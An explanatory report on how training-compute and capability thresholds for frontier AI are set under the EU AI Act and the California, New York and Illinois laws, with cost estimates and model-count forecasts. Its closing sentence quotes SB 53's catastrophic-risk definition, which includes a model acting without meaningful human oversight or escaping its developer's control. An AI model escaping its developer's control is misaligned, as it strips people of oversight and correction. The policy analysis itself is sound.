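# How compute and capability thresholds for frontier AI are set, and why safety limits can fall below what developers prefer

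## What thresholds for frontier AI measure and what they trigger

Thresholds for frontier AI are numbers or descriptions that determine which AI models must meet safety obligations. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments have written thresholds into law, AI developers have adopted others in their own policies, and some researchers have proposed limits that nobody may exceed. Developers and the public have different stakes in where a threshold is set, so a regulator's safety limit can fall below the one developers would choose. Fisheries managers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since they too must limit a profitable activity without knowing exactly how much is too much.

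### Counting operations

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it runs training data through the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used ten times as much compute as one trained with 10^25.

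Compute in this sense is the total number of operations performed, not the speed at which they are performed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a widely used chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at 312 trillion operations per second. A developer can work out the total from its hardware records or from the model's design. The European Union accepts both methods, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

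The calculation from design is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls six operations per parameter per token the standard approximation for training compute. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the computer works out how to change the parameter.

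Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has about 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two gives 6.3 × 10^24, and six times that is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta's Llama Team published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). About 200,000 A100 chips would need a week at full speed to perform that many operations. The rule also reproduces the published figures for two smaller models, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU Clarifies AI Model Thresholds in New Regulatory Guidelines*.

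| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Result of the rule (FLOP) | Published figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's example | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which obligations apply. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and American state laws use 10^26.

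A capability threshold is a level of model ability, defined by a description or a test score, beyond which obligations apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Most company safety policies use capability thresholds. The Forum presents them as a compromise because they are more directly related to the danger than a count of computing operations and easier to establish than the probability of a disaster.

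A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or developer will accept. Aviation regulators set such limits, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and can check aircraft against decades of data on how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so regulators and developers who try to derive a threshold from a tolerable amount of harm have to rely on expert judgement instead.

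Heim and Koessler connect the three measures in one chain of reasoning. More training compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the errors add up, so they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They would therefore use the measures in sequence. A developer whose planned training run will exceed the compute threshold notifies the regulator and tests the finished model. Comparing the test results with capability thresholds determines which safeguards the model needs. A judgement of risk comes last and covers factors that testing the model can't reveal, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well society could cope with an attack. Because such risk estimates are still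 immature, Heim and Koessler would use them to inform the decision but not to determine it.

This order follows a principle of proportion. A crude measure should trigger only light duties, such as notification and testing, while a burdensome safeguard should require better evidence. Other fields of law work in the same way. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. A large user count justifies examining a platform but does not show that it is harmful.

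A model below the compute threshold never reaches the capability tests, so the later stages cannot catch a dangerous model that the threshold misses. A law can reduce this problem by letting the regulator designate models below the threshold, but the regulator then has to find those models by some other means.

### The case for compute, and Hooker's objections

Compute thresholds are appealing largely for practical reasons. Large training runs are expensive and take months to plan, so a developer knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, and therefore how much compute, before training begins. Duties can then start early enough to protect the model from theft during training. Cloud companies can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data, because their billing records show how long each customer used their chips. The thresholds are also hard to cheat, since reducing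 the compute used for a given design normally produces a weaker model.

Compute thresholds also keep small firms and universities outside the rules, because large amounts of compute are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they call optimistic. The full cost of a model is far higher. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts GPT-4 at about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, and cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that it cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

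Capability tests have few of these advantages. Nobody can run them before the model exists, and developers and researchers have not agreed on a standard set. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Developers that want a low score also have ways to produce one.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) accepts several of the practical points but rejects the conclusion. Sara Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Her main objection is that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data, better training methods and new designs let small models overtake large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual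 model from Cohere's researchers, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

These comparisons are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because they sort models by size rather than by compute. Training a small model can use a great deal of compute if the developer trains it on enough text. According to *UberWeb*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than twice the total for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, are better evidence for the same objection. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once required 10^26 FLOP would require 10^25 about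 two and a half years later.

Hooker also argues that no government has justified its threshold. To justify 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP scientifically, researchers would have to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and they have a poor record at this. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict a model's average error well but its particular abilities badly. Some abilities seem to arrive suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Supporters of thresholds see such jumps as a reason to examine the largest models before anyone relies on them, while Hooker sees them as evidence that nobody knows where to set the threshold. Both inferences seem sound, and together they suggest that a compute threshold is more defensible as a way to choose which models to examine than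 as a claim about where danger begins.

Hooker also finds the unit underspecified. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. *UberWeb* counts only those, while Hooker would count the compute of every part. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run, because in 2024 it usually came to about 1 per cent of the total, whereas the European Union's law counts it. A developer close to the threshold has an incentive to prefer whichever method gives the lower number.

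The objection to training-compute thresholds that has gained the most force since 2024 is that they leave out compute that a developer or user spends after training, such as when a model produces many answers and keeps the best, or reasons at length before it replies. Hooker cites an estimate that a group of such techniques yields gains of 5 to 20 times. Heim and Koessler knew of these gains but thought they were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough compute in use might make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach", though it adds that a model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute without much further research. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, still regards training-compute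 thresholds as a useful pre-screen, but not as sufficient on their own.

Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. This would give them a predictable amount of work, and the threshold would never go out of date. But because scrutiny would depend on rank instead of danger, if most new models became dangerous in the same year, most would escape examination. Developers also could not be certain before training whether their models would be examined. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the limited role of compute in existing laws. Their reply works well against the charge that compute is a poor measure of risk, which they concede, but less well against the charge that dangerous models may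 fall below the threshold.

### Triggers and ceilings

Some thresholds are triggers, which impose duties on developers who cross them, and others are ceilings, which developers may not cross. Most existing thresholds are triggers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how a law could combine the two, with lower thresholds for registration and testing and a higher one beyond which nobody may develop or deploy a model, apart from narrow exceptions such as an international consortium for safety research. If a company's policy requires certain safeguards at a capability threshold and the company cannot build them, the trigger acts as a ceiling until it can.

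For both types, a lower number is stricter, since a lower trigger subjects more models to the duties and a lower ceiling permits less. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 exceeding 10^26. On that forecast, lowering a trigger from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models it covers. The forecast also implies that a fixed trigger will cover more models each year. A fixed ceiling, by contrast, becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms let developers reach greater capability without exceeding it.

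A lower trigger means a developer must spend money on tests, audits and security, and perhaps release its model later. It also means disclosure, which companies dislike partly because it can be embarrassing and partly because, as Heim and Koessler note, published capability results could reveal a firm's progress in algorithms to its competitors. The developer may also lose market position to rivals that stay just under the threshold or work in a country without one. A lower ceiling costs more because the developer forgoes the larger model and whatever it would have earned.

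When a trigger is raised, fewer models undergo testing, and the public may learn of a dangerous ability only after release. Raising a ceiling permits more dangerous models. How much the public loses depends on the reason for the change. If research has shown that models of a certain size are harmless, a regulator can raise the threshold with little loss to the public. But if a regulator raises it because chips have become cheaper and too many firms now fall within the rules, it accepts a higher level of risk for society, as Heim and Koessler point out. The new threshold could be the same in both cases. A low threshold can also have drawbacks for the public. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, warns that compute thresholds could divert safety staff from harms that are already occurring.

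A regulator that is unsure where danger begins can leave a safety buffer by acting at a level below the one it believes to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest a roughly tenfold buffer in compute, to allow for later techniques that make an already trained model more capable.

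## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) for general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on duties that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

### How the presumption works

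Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model (a company that puts one on the Union market) must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content, according to the copy of the Commission's guidelines on PPC Land. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

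Under the current wording of the law, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is classified as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has such capabilities until the provider shows otherwise.

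Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The second condition matters more because developers plan training runs in advance. Erben and colleagues divide this planning into stages. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows how many chips it could use but little about the final design. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training make the compute estimate more reliable. Between a few days and two weeks before training, the developer fixes the design and commits the chips. Erben and colleagues consider this last stage the best time to notify the Commission, because the developer is fairly certain how much compute the run will use but has not yet started it.

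A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute exceeds the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. That is difficult when notifying early, because an untrained model has no capabilities to test. The provider can at most compare its design with existing models, as Erben and colleagues suggest.

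The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. Others concern test results and how widely people use the model.

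### What counts towards the total

The Act does not specify how much compute makes a model "general-purpose", but the Commission set a figure in its guidelines of July 2025. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final text uses 10^23 for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) links the figure to a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data. Such a model would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. When the guidelines appeared, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this lower threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general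 purpose AI model or not* (2025).

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to PPC Land, a company becomes a provider itself if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Pinsent Masons described an earlier version that set the limit for changes to systemic-risk models at a third of the 10^25 threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the final test allows nearly four times as much further training before a company takes on a provider's duties.

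It is unclear which computation the original developer must include in the "cumulative" total. Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, covers activities that improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data, which is material that one model produces for another to learn from. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. This criterion would exclude synthetic data generation, and they acknowledge the conflict with the recital.

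Erben and colleagues also consider a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and merges them into one, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. They would count only the largest part, mainly because this is practical, though they admit that a developer could use the rule to hide compute. For example, a developer could merge ten models just under the threshold into one that is still officially under it.

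Heim and Koessler put further training after the main run at about 1 per cent of total compute, but it can now take a much larger share. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on this stage to improve the model's reasoning. In a later study, Heim and his co-authors acknowledge that they would probably not have expected this shift a year earlier.

Even with an agreed definition, the total is approximate. Estimates from hardware records and from a model's design can differ by up to a factor of two, so a provider that reports 7 × 10^24 FLOP by one method might be above the threshold by the other. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures and that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

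### Why 10^25

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and the two reached a final agreement in December 2023. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a Q&A, explains that the Act "initially" uses 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues, who were advising the Commission's own research service, could say only that this was "likely" the reason. If they had to infer it, the negotiators probably published no calculation linking the number to an amount of harm and left no clear record of who had argued for a different one.

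The models of the time fit the Commission's explanation. In the data behind *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and four models exceeded 10^25. The negotiators had thus set the threshold just below the leading group of models. A threshold of 10^26, the figure in American state laws, would have covered none of them.

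Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, raised an early objection in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), where he estimated the cost of reaching each threshold. He assumed an Nvidia H100 chip that performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second at full speed, runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, and rents for $2 an hour. That gives 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million, close to Heim and Koessler's figure. Clark added 50 per cent for failed runs and other problems, which gave $10.4 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26.

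He argued that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French developer Mistral. He predicted that the Union would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected. The number of models above the threshold has since grown quickly, which supports his prediction. The number of companies is less clear, because one company can train many models and the Commission still wrote of "a handful" at the end of 2024.

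### How many models exceed it

Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They begin with the total compute available for AI worldwide, which grows 3.4-fold a year in one forecast. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew faster, at 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. Kumar and Manning average the two rates, giving the slower one three times the weight, and get growth of about 4.1-fold a year.

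They then assume that developers will use 40 per cent of this compute to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent for models released in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research and to running finished models. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they extend the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when the largest models took most of it. In 2023, about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra's size. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. For example, they vary the largest model's share of a year's compute from 5 to 50 per cent.

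| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the predicted interval. However, they had fitted the method to data from those years, which weakens the test. Their median estimate of 23 models for the end of 2024 is close to the 24 that Epoch AI found, but for that year they had fixed the size of the largest model at its known value.

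By April 2025 Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above the threshold, two of them above 10^26. The forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 is the best available guide to the present number, but it has errors in both directions. The database leaves out obscure models, which makes the forecast too low, but it also counts some models that fall outside the Act, for instance because their developers offer them only in China. Erben and colleagues projected the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals stretched from 25 models to 2,007, a range too wide to be much help to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire.

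### The proposal to raise the threshold

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts, which do not represent the Commission's position. In one of them, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think the Commission should use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that a threshold of 10^25 covers too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

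This recommendation rests on the claim that older models are harmless and on the regulator's limited capacity. Only the first reason concerns safety, and it is uncertain, since Erben and colleagues themselves write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

A single increase would not last long either. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, more than the intended 10 to 20. Erben and colleagues therefore discuss a threshold that moves with the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning calculate that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Like Hooker's yearly ranking, it would leave developers unsure in advance whether their models would be covered. A leading company could also shift the threshold for everyone by choosing when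 to disclose its compute. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

Another of the six studies described in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities without using compute. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method, to condense models' scores on varied existing tests into a few overall measures. The Commission could then compare any model directly with the most advanced ones, but only after the model has been trained.

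### Dividing by 27 or multiplying by 125

Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what the Commission wants to hold constant. Suppose it wants to examine every model at least as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when the negotiators agreed on the Act. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers can reach that capability three years later with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times less compute. The threshold for December 2026 would be

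10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP,

slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

Now suppose the Commission wants to examine only the leading group, as it did in 2023. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times larger after three years, and the threshold would be

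10^25 × 125 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The higher one, 1.25 × 10^27, is also sensitive to the growth rate, since fourfold annual growth would give 6.4 × 10^26. It might cover fewer models than the original four, because Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only two models will exceed 10^27 by the end of 2026. The proposed 10^26 follows the same logic of raising the threshold as compute grows. Growth of four- to fivefold a year would have multiplied the threshold by 8 to 11 between December 2023 and June 2025, when the experts finished their work.

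Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and better hardware, which is a reason to raise it because larger runs become affordable. Legally, the threshold should probably rise, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

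Whether raising the threshold would be safe is less clear. With efficiency tripling yearly, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be as capable as one trained with about 8 × 10^26 in December 2023, which is 16 times the compute used to train Gemini Ultra. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the law would no longer presume that this model poses a systemic risk, even though it would be far more capable than any model the negotiators had in mind. Erben and colleagues reply that society may have adapted by then, partly by using other AI models for defence. They would address the spread of older capabilities by other legal means and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

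Nobody knows with much confidence how fast algorithms are improving at the frontier, because the experiments needed to measure it are too expensive. The earlier estimate of a doubling every nine months comes to about 2.5 times a year. The next table shows what happens at higher assumed rates.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Compute that matches 10^25 FLOP after one year | After three years |
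|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

If training efficiency improves 3 times a year, training compute grows faster than efficiency, and a compute threshold can still separate the leading models from the rest. If efficiency improves 6 times a year, it grows slightly faster than compute. After three years, the threshold would then have to be below 10^23 FLOP to cover equally capable models, which is lower than the level at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. If efficiency improves 16 times a year, the threshold would have to fall over the same period to the number of operations a single A100 chip can perform in about three months.

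The compute needed to reach a given capability can't have fallen 60-fold every year since 2023. If it had, one A100 could now train a model as capable as that year's leading ones in under two days. But if it fell that fast for even one year, developers could match a model at the threshold with a sixtieth of the compute. Lowering the threshold to follow them would cover hundreds of harmless older models, so the Commission would have to rely on capability tests and designation instead.

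### The unfinished review

The Commission has been discussing the threshold since at least August 2025, when MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that it would brief national governments on its plans in September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. If the Commission keeps to these priorities, it may change the threshold before it improves the criteria, which are the main alternative to a compute threshold.

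By April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and national governments had urged an update, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. Updating it would help the rules keep up with the technology but reduce legal certainty, because companies plan training runs around the published number and a change could catch them partway through. In September Bertin Martens, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, also called for a review in an interview with United Daily News (2026). He expected hundreds of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming years, and said that some leading European start-ups already train their models in the United States, partly for the computing capacity and partly to avoid uncertainty about European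 rules.

Lawmakers first amended the AI Act in 2026. They postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in employment and credit, but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's AI Office then began to enforce those duties. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), and United Daily News reports that they went to about 30 companies.

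In late November 2026, the official text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. Until it does, the presumption of systemic risk also applies to models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. There would be roughly 50 such models by the end of 2026, based on Kumar and Manning's median figures.

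## American state laws and the threshold of 10^26 operations

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The number comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Lawmakers have since kept the compute threshold but changed the test they combine with it from the cost of training to the developer's revenue.

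### One number in five texts

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, including how they protected the models and how the models performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By then California's legislature had used the same number in SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists what SB 1047 would have required, including safety protocols before training, a way to shut the model down, and outside audits. SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and it is the only one of the five texts to contain something like a ceiling.

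| Text | Compute (FLOP) | Added test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Report training, security and test results to the federal government | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocols, shutdown mechanism, audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Vetoed September 2024 |
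| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | In force from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |

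SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is more specific than the European law about what counts towards the total. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material changes. Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by changing the number format its chips use. New York's law has the same wording.

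A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the state laws only if it has itself used 10^26 operations to train a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A start-up that makes modest changes to someone else's large model therefore seems to fall outside these laws. In the European Union, the same start-up would become a provider once its changes used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

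### The veto and smaller models

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, he agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology.

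SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold, so it can still miss dangerous smaller models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. The biggest change is the lighter burden on developers, who must publish and report information but do not face a state power to stop a release. Missing a dangerous small model would still be a serious failure, but the law does not impose heavy restrictions on the basis of a crude measure.

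New York's legislature came closer to dealing with small models. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the original act also covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a model above the threshold. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. The final definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), omits distillation and covers only models whose own training used more than 10^26 FLOP.

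### What the California experts advised

At the time of the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill but devoted a chapter to thresholds. Its main advice was to choose a measure that matches the purpose of the law. A state that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies by headcount or revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse, it should use models' results on tests of dangerous abilities. If it is worried about large-scale disruption, it should count users.

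Bommasani and colleagues then list three practical considerations. Developers need to know early whether a law covers them, because they can hardly change how they handle training data if they find out only after release. People also have to agree on how to measure the quantity, and outsiders should be able to check it. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them, and widespread non-compliance followed.

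Training compute does well on timing and fairly well on measurement, but Bommasani and colleagues still advise against using it alone. They would use it, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. They are more critical of thresholds based on general company characteristics. A threshold based on company size could miss a small company with an influential model, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and could cover a huge firm from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. They consider test results and observed impact more promising, but nobody has settled which tests are trustworthy, and developers of openly available models often do not know who uses their models.

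The draft received more than 60 public comments, mostly from universities, industry and non-profit groups. All the commenters who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged serious flaws in them, but some still thought the thresholds were necessary, while others wanted the experts to reject them more firmly.

SB 53 follows only part of this advice. It uses compute as a filter and adds a second measure, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended, but that measure is revenue, the kind of company characteristic they had warned about. The 10^26 FLOP requirement excludes large firms that are only experimenting, but it doesn't address the case of a small company with a dangerous model. By their main principle, revenue is a reasonable way to spare small firms but a poor way to find dangerous models.

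### From training cost to revenue

The $100 million cost test in SB 1047 would have made little difference at first. On Clark's estimate, 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in 2024, so a model that passed the compute test would usually have passed the cost test too. But the bill required both, and computation tends to become cheaper. If the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost $52 million, and a developer could use up to

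10^26 × 100 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

before the law applied. Every fall in the price of computation would have raised the threshold, whether or not anyone had shown that larger models were safe.

A revenue test avoids this problem but can treat developers differently even when their models may be equally dangerous. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs each about $208 million by Clark's figures. One had revenue of $2 billion the previous year and the other had $300 million. A cost test would treat them alike, but SB 53 treats them differently because their revenues differ.

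| Under SB 53 | Revenue of $2 billion | Revenue of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
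| Refrain from punishing staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Face fines of up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules | Yes | No |

The smaller company's basic report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, but it need not describe the model's dangers. The act's penalty clause applies only to developers above the revenue threshold, so the state can do little to enforce even these lighter duties. New York's law has the same limitation, although it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

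The argument for the revenue test is that a company with more money can better afford safety staff and legal advice. But revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford, since a start-up can raise a great deal from investors before it sells anything. Any company that can pay for a training run of this size could probably also afford to write a safety framework. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the fuller duties by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary.

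The laws let developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue set the most important threshold. Their frameworks must explain how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

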